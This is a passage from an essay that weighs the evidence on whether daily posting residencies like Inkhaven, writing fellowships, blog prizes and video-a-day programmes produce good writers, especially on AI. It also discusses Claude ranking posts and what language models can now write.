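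Andrew Gelman, a statistician and longtime blogger, read some of the April residents' posts. In *Blogging and writing style* (2026), he said he didn't think one technical explainer would interest the general public. He thought this was fine, because people write to work out half-formed ideas, and bloggers write for themselves, not for him. By that standard a post can succeed without readers, but it won't help anyone who took Alexander's advice because they wanted readers.

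There is little evidence on whether residents gained an audience. In *30 Days of Writing*, rivalvoices lists six pieces they liked from the month, one they really liked, and four new paid subscribers across two blogs. They were pleased, and it was more than they were used to, but it isn't enough to live on.

### Whether the writing improved

The second cohort, in April 2026, had about 55 residents, and only one failed to publish every day. *links for april 2026* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2026) reports more than 1,500 posts and 800,000 words. mingyuan, who had attended the first residency, was less impressed halfway through the second. *A tale of two Inkhavens* describes less experimentation, many slip-ups, and some residents using language models to write their posts. mingyuan admitted to some nostalgia, but Goodhart's law would predict that residents would use models to meet the quota.

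In *Getting Claude to rank the Inkhaven bloggers*, Sean Herrington, a participant, gave Claude Opus 4.6 eight posts at a time and asked it to rank them by whether a typical LessWrong reader would want more of the same. He turned the rankings into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which a post with score a beats a post with score b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). The project cost $40.

About two weeks into the month he published an update, *Ranking inkhaven bloggers*, with a graph of scores over time. He concluded that nobody was improving, but some residents consistently scored well above the others. The top author was 2.75 standard deviations above the average, with a margin of error of 0.08.

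This is the only attempt to measure quality over time at Inkhaven, and it is weak evidence against the idea that daily posting quickly builds skill. Two weeks is a short time to improve at writing. Claude scored only the first 4,000 characters of each post, so the scores couldn't show whether anyone had learned to keep a long essay coherent. They were also guesses at one community's taste. Residents may also have used their best ideas and half-finished drafts first. If their ideas got worse while their prose got better, the scores would stay flat.

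Vishal Prasad, who attended the first two residencies and took over running the third, rejects the charge that much of the output was slop. He lists Inkhaven posts that he considers very good, and argues that strong thinkers and writers can produce valuable work fast. His examples support this, but some come from people who were strong writers before they arrived, such as Tsvi BT, whom Pace had called an established blogger. Those posts show that good writers can still write well under a daily deadline, but they are weaker evidence that the deadline makes people good writers.

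Prasad seems to agree. He wants later cohorts to produce better, more ambitious work, and he says the choice of residents is almost certainly the dominant factor. The third cohort began on 10 November 2026 and is due to finish on 11 December. Prasad planned for 40 residents, ten fewer than he counted in the second, with many more applicants to choose from. He also planned more workshops and group readings, and regular office hours with Alexander. If this cohort's posts are better, it will be hard to tell whether teaching or admissions improved them.

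### A fairer test

Inkhaven has never had a comparison group. While the first cohort was still writing, a commenter on Pace's *8 Questions* suggested an easy substitute. Pace could list the applicants who had only just got in or only just missed out, and later ask someone who didn't know which were which to compare how their writing developed. The two groups should have started out about equally good. A lottery for the last places would be better, because Pace's judgement couldn't affect who got them.

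Even an admissions lottery would test the whole residency, including a month off work and the company of other writers, rather than daily posting alone. To test Alexander's advice, the organisers could admit everyone and randomly assign half the residents to post daily and half to write one long piece a week. Each resident would submit an essay from before the residency and another written six months after it, with a week to work on each. Judges would score the essays without knowing who wrote them, when, or on which schedule. As a separate measure, the organisers could count each blog's regular readers after a year.

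One cohort of 40 would be too small to detect a modest benefit. With 20 people on each schedule, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/20), or 0.89 standard deviations, which would put the average daily blogger ahead of about 81% of the weekly ones. Three such cohorts would lower the detectable difference to about 0.51 standard deviations.

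## Evidence from programmes for writing about AI

When Patel asked what a funder should do to get ten more Scott Alexanders, Alexander recommended a fellowship with a good editor. He didn't suggest paying people to post every day. Others have tried large prizes or a daily quota of videos. These programmes recruited very different people and none had a control group, but each tested a different theory of why good writing about AI is scarce.

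### Money

On the podcast, Alexander partly remembered a blogging prize but wasn't sure whether $100,000 was the top prize or the whole pool. *We're announcing a $100,000 blog prize* (Whitaker, 2022) offered up to five awards of $100,000 each, or $500,000 in total, for new and recent blogs, plus grants to promising young writers.

Nick Whitaker wanted more public writing on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, the view that the far future matters a great deal morally. AI was only one possible subject. *Effective Ideas is announcing a $100,000 blog prize*, a LessWrong post that reproduces the announcement, lists Aschenbrenner as one of the four judges, two years before he published *Situational Awareness*. Longview Philanthropy supported the prize, as did the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that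 went bankrupt that November. Would-be bloggers had most of the year to respond before then.

Whitaker said on the Effective Altruism Forum that one timeless post could win, and suggested two posts of more than 500 words a month, or four shorter ones, as a good pace. He defended the size of the prize money by saying that if 100 bloggers entered, they could expect an average of $5,000 each for a year of part-time work. Critics on the forum replied that only people with savings could afford that gamble. One had considered cutting their working hours to start a blog, but admitted they might take time off from blogging if they won.

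Several commenters said the announcement had encouraged them to start a blog. If Alexander was right that only about three extra people started one, and the judges had given all five awards, each new blogger would have cost about $167,000. He couldn't remember who won, and his count covers only blogs he noticed, but he would probably have noticed a large number of good new ones.

A commenter contrasted the $100,000 prize with an offer by Drew DeVault, a free-software developer, who paid $20 to anyone who started a blog and another $20 if they wrote three more posts within six months. The commenter said several of the blogs were still active two and a half years later, so a small payment may be enough for someone who only needs an excuse to start.

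People seem much more willing to write a single essay for money. Patel received his roughly 600 entries for a prize pool of $20,000, or about $33 per essay, although his large audience must have helped. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, got 135 submissions to a 2023 contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. Many people evidently have something to say about AI when someone asks a good question and promises to read the answers. Few of them have to keep finding new questions, which is most of the work of running a blog.

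### An editor's approval

Alexander recommended Clara Collier's fellowship to Patel. Collier edits Asterisk, a magazine that publishes long articles on AI and other subjects. Alexander thought many able people needed someone with authority to tell them that a post was good, edit it and put it online, after which starting their own blog would take less courage. He reluctantly concluded that perhaps there should be mainstream media, because journalists often do well when they move to Substack and he suspected that many would never have started blogs without a newspaper job first. Paul Krugman, for instance, already knew that people liked his columns.

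Asterisk argued in its request for funding that there was already a lot of writing about AI, but much of it was shallow, insular or both. The editors found that conversations at AI offices and co-working spaces were better than anything online, so they looked for people who understood a subject such as safety research, chips or Chinese AI but felt uncomfortable writing in public. If the editors are right, the field has enough posts, but the people with the most to add aren't writing them.

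Asterisk's *AI Blogging Fellowship* offered 15 people a writing coach, editing, weekly workshops, mentors and $1,000. Each fellow was to write three posts between 24 August and 6 October 2025 while keeping their job. At about ten hours a week, including workshops and comments on other fellows' drafts, that allowed at most 20 hours for each post. An Inkhaven resident publishes ten times as many posts over a shorter period. Alexander was one of the mentors, and advertised the programme in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 391*. The fellowship's slower pace is compatible with his advice to post every day, because the fellows had already spent years acquiring something to say.

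Many people want to write about AI, judging by applications to two programmes. According to Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows*, a directory entry for the newsletter of one programme, more than 900 people applied, so fewer than 2% could get in. Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025*, which is for writers on technology and democracy, attracted over 800 applicants for nine places.

The numbers are weaker evidence of how many people could write well about AI. Asterisk's application form took under 20 minutes, and many applicants may have liked the idea of being a writer more than the work of writing. But if even one in twenty of those it turned down could have written something useful, that would be about 44 people, enough for almost three more cohorts. They could all have started blogs without Asterisk, but presumably many didn't, which is some evidence for Alexander's view that people want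 permission.

The fellowship was expensive for the amount of writing it required. Asterisk budgeted $40,000 for a contractor to run it and $30,000 for stipends, or about $1,560 for each of 45 planned posts. Asterisk would reply that it wanted to produce writers as well as posts. The fellows chose subjects including law, the military, development economics and biosecurity, so the programme attracted people with knowledge that most AI bloggers lack. Whether they kept writing matters more than the quality of three posts written with a professional editor's help, but there is much less evidence about that than there is for Inkhaven's first cohort.

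### A video a day

In July 2026 nearly 60 people moved into Lighthaven for a month to make videos in a programme called Plz Don't Kill Us, which Transformer describes in an article of the same name. The blogger Aella and Lighthaven's Ronny Fernandez organised the programme, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI risk organisation, partly funded it. Under a rule almost the same as Inkhaven's, fellows had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11.59 pm every day or leave.

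Fellows could make videos about any subject, as long as they weren't carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. The organisers worked hard to persuade fellows that the videos didn't have to be about AI, because they wanted them to build audiences who would trust them if they later had something to say about it. One of the most watched videos showed a fellow trying to make salt out of his own tears. The programme is therefore a much better test of whether daily posting can produce popular creators than of whether it improves writing about AI.

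Most fellows didn't go viral. The big success on AI was a video by Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, debunking misinformation about data centres' water use. It got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes. Andy Masley's very long Substack post on the same issue, which Transformer calls influential, had 452 likes. But NessAiver was already skilled enough to pass for one of the mentors, so the daily rule doesn't explain much of that skill, though it may have given NessAiver more attempts. Another fellow, Avalon Warren, already had a large audience before the programme, with over 1.3 million followers for videos about hair, make-up and fashion. Warren's post about an AI security breach during the programme brought the subject to people who would probably never open a blog about it.

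keltan, one of the organisers, hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising. Once it ended he said its main contribution had been to find valuable people whom nobody had noticed. The organisers hadn't done a full evaluation by the time the article appeared. The journalist watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one arguing against taking extinction risk seriously, even though Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make one. Sixty people making something every day while living together may produce less variety than their number suggests.

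The Frame Fellowship, also in the Bay Area, ran a less frantic version from January to March 2026. Its organisers reported that 11 creators made more than 260 pieces of content in eight weeks, or about three a week each, and drew an estimated 7 million views. A single NessAiver video got nearly as many views. The organisers also said that 60% of the fellows went on to get funding, contracts or partnerships, and concluded that a second cohort should make more videos and get feedback faster. This supports posting often for short videos, which take little time to make and get a quick response. Writers have far fewer chances to learn from essays that take 20 hours each.

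### Useful readers and employers

A specialist doesn't need millions of views. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of writers below the top rank, one person argued that someone who gets only ten points of karma a month can still be an intellectual heavyweight compared with the general population, and guessed that perhaps 1% of people could produce even half-reasonable opinions on such forums. Bloggers tend to compare themselves with the most popular authors on the site and forget everyone who never posts.

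Votes are also a poor measure of how useful a post is. A post that reaches the front page on a quiet day can collect far more votes than an equally good one on a busy day. One participant proposed judging quality by the logarithm of the votes, so that 100 votes count twice as much as ten rather than ten times as much. Another pointed out that people still find obscure posts later by searching the forum or reading everything under a topic. Those readers may well be working on the problem, and a few of them could matter more to a specialist than thousands of casual readers.

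Regular writing may also help people get hired. One participant argued that employers should value consistent, self-motivated work on important topics as a strong signal, since most applicants only want to get through the day. A second participant said that they and hiring managers they work with had invited people to apply after reading their personal writing, and had hired some of them. This person warned that writing isn't a reliable way to get a job and that nobody should write merely to look hireable.

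Asterisk reported a similar shortage. Several AI policy organisations had asked its editors to recommend writers to hire, and the editors usually had nobody to suggest. Austin Chen of Manifund, the platform where Asterisk was raising money, said Manifund also struggled to find people who wrote clearly and understood the projects it funded. Both had a reason to stress the shortage, since Asterisk was asking for donations to train writers and Chen was explaining why he had given $10,000. Patel's search is harder to dismiss because he put his own money into using essays to find a research collaborator.

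None of these people said how many bloggers they had read for each one they hired. Employers remember the impressive candidate with a blog, and don't hear about the many others whose posts did nothing for them. The testimony is a good reason to have some public writing to show an employer, but not much of a reason to write 365 pieces a year. An employer who reads three of those at random may pick three that the writer rushed.

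### Errors, explainers and second-hand opinions

Posting often is harder when the subject is technical and disputed. On the podcast, Alexander told Patel that a research-heavy post takes him perhaps five to ten hours to research. Seven of those a week would take 35 to 70 hours for the research alone. A daily blogger with a job has to choose subjects that need almost no research, or write about difficult ones without researching them.

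An academic in the forum discussion enjoyed writing blog posts more than papers but trusted blog posts much less, including their own, because reviewers make academics back up every claim in a paper. Blog readers can also correct mistakes, often faster, but a blogger who has promised another post the next day has little time to check whether the critics are right. Even NessAiver's hit video needed a follow-up to add nuance, and many of its viewers probably never saw the follow-up.

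A controversial post can also attract readers whether or not it is right. On his first day at the first Inkhaven residency, Mikhail Samin published an attack on its host, Lightcone. Alexander remembers it as the first post from the residency that he discussed with several friends. He thought the criticisms were wrong and unfair, but he still gave Samin "extremely grudging" praise for having the spirit of a true blogger. That spirit makes posts entertaining, but it is less clear that it improves debate about AI safety.

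Alexander would rather daily bloggers wrote from experience, or at least read the books they discuss, than save time by repeating what they have read elsewhere. He thinks that when someone forms an opinion from tweets by a person who read only the review, most of that opinion comes from the prejudices of the people passing it on. He includes himself in this criticism. He reviewed *Seeing Like a State*, a book about the failures of grand state planning, when it was already a favourite among Silicon Valley bloggers, and thinks it would have been more useful to search a library for an equally good book that nobody was discussing.

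Asterisk's editors found the same fault when they called AI writing insular, but fixing it doesn't have to be slow. A teacher who sees every day how pupils use chatbots, or an engineer who watches a model fail at a real job, has new facts without doing special research. Asterisk listed detailed accounts of how people use AI in different fields among the things it most wanted. A writer with that kind of job could post daily and still be original, at least until they stopped learning new things from it. But those who know AI policy only from other people's posts would do better to post less and read more.

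Explainers are another easy way to fill a schedule, but Alexander finds something hollow about the ones Inkhaven residents ask him to edit. His example is an explainer about AI, which could cover prompting tips, objections to data centres or the number of layers in a model. Alexander joked that you might as well start printing a model's weights. The writer's only reason for writing is a feeling that they ought to explain AI, and that gives them no reason to choose one topic over another.

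Someone who believes AI is a scam and wants to convince others has no such problem, because the essay consists of their reasons. For those who must write an explainer, Alexander suggests answering a question somebody might really ask, such as what they can use AI for, and imagining a child who wants to know. This advice is especially useful for AI safety, where a beginner can spend a month summarising arguments that better writers have already summarised. He also says that "this is mostly true, but I don't know how to answer one objection" is a perfectly good thesis. Contested technical subjects offer plenty of essays like that, and most don't require the writer to reach a confident conclusion before a midnight deadline.

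### What a model can already write

Language models can now write a clear, competent post on almost any familiar subject faster than a person can read one. A beginner who spends years reaching that standard may therefore end up writing posts that readers could get from a model for free.

The podcast guests expected something like this, though they didn't know when. Patel recalled a prediction market that gave about a 15% chance that an AI would write a post as good as Alexander's by 2027. Alexander guessed it would happen once AI agents became good, which in the AI 2027 scenario was around late 2026. He saw two obstacles. Companies had trained their models to write in a kind of corporate voice, and a model that could manage about an hour's work couldn't plan and research a post that took him most of a day.

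As of late 2026, the second obstacle is much smaller. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Research for an essay differs from software, and its quality is harder to check, but the many hours a good post takes are no longer enough reason to expect models to fail.

Patel's essay contest provides limited and ambiguous evidence. After he published the three winning essays, a reader complained that one was AI-generated, citing a detection tool but accepting that such tools sometimes flag human writing. Either a largely machine-written essay beat almost 600 others in a contest for original thinking, or the reader mistook a winning human writer's prose for a machine's. The reader also thought the prompt given to the model had contained a new idea, which the model had watered down over 1,000 words.

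That complaint fits Alexander's test of whether a piece contains anything a reader couldn't regenerate from a prompt. When he described the test, he started listing what might still make an essay on a common topic worth reading, then deleted the list because readers could have produced it themselves in thirty seconds.

The test applies to a post's content, so a human needn't have typed every word. If a safety researcher gives a model private notes on a failed experiment, the post contains something no reader could have got by asking a model, even if the prose is dull. A beautifully written human summary of a famous paper may contain nothing of the kind. This favours the specialists Asterisk was looking for, since they have information that isn't in the models' training data. It also makes fluent prose, which daily practice is most likely to improve, less valuable than it was when Alexander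 started.

Practice could still help people decide what they think, which no model can do for them. But the change affects Alexander's leading indicator as well as his advice. A daily blog used to be evidence that its author had stamina and a supply of ideas. An employer or reader who finds a new one today can't assume either, because a model could have written a month of posts in an afternoon.
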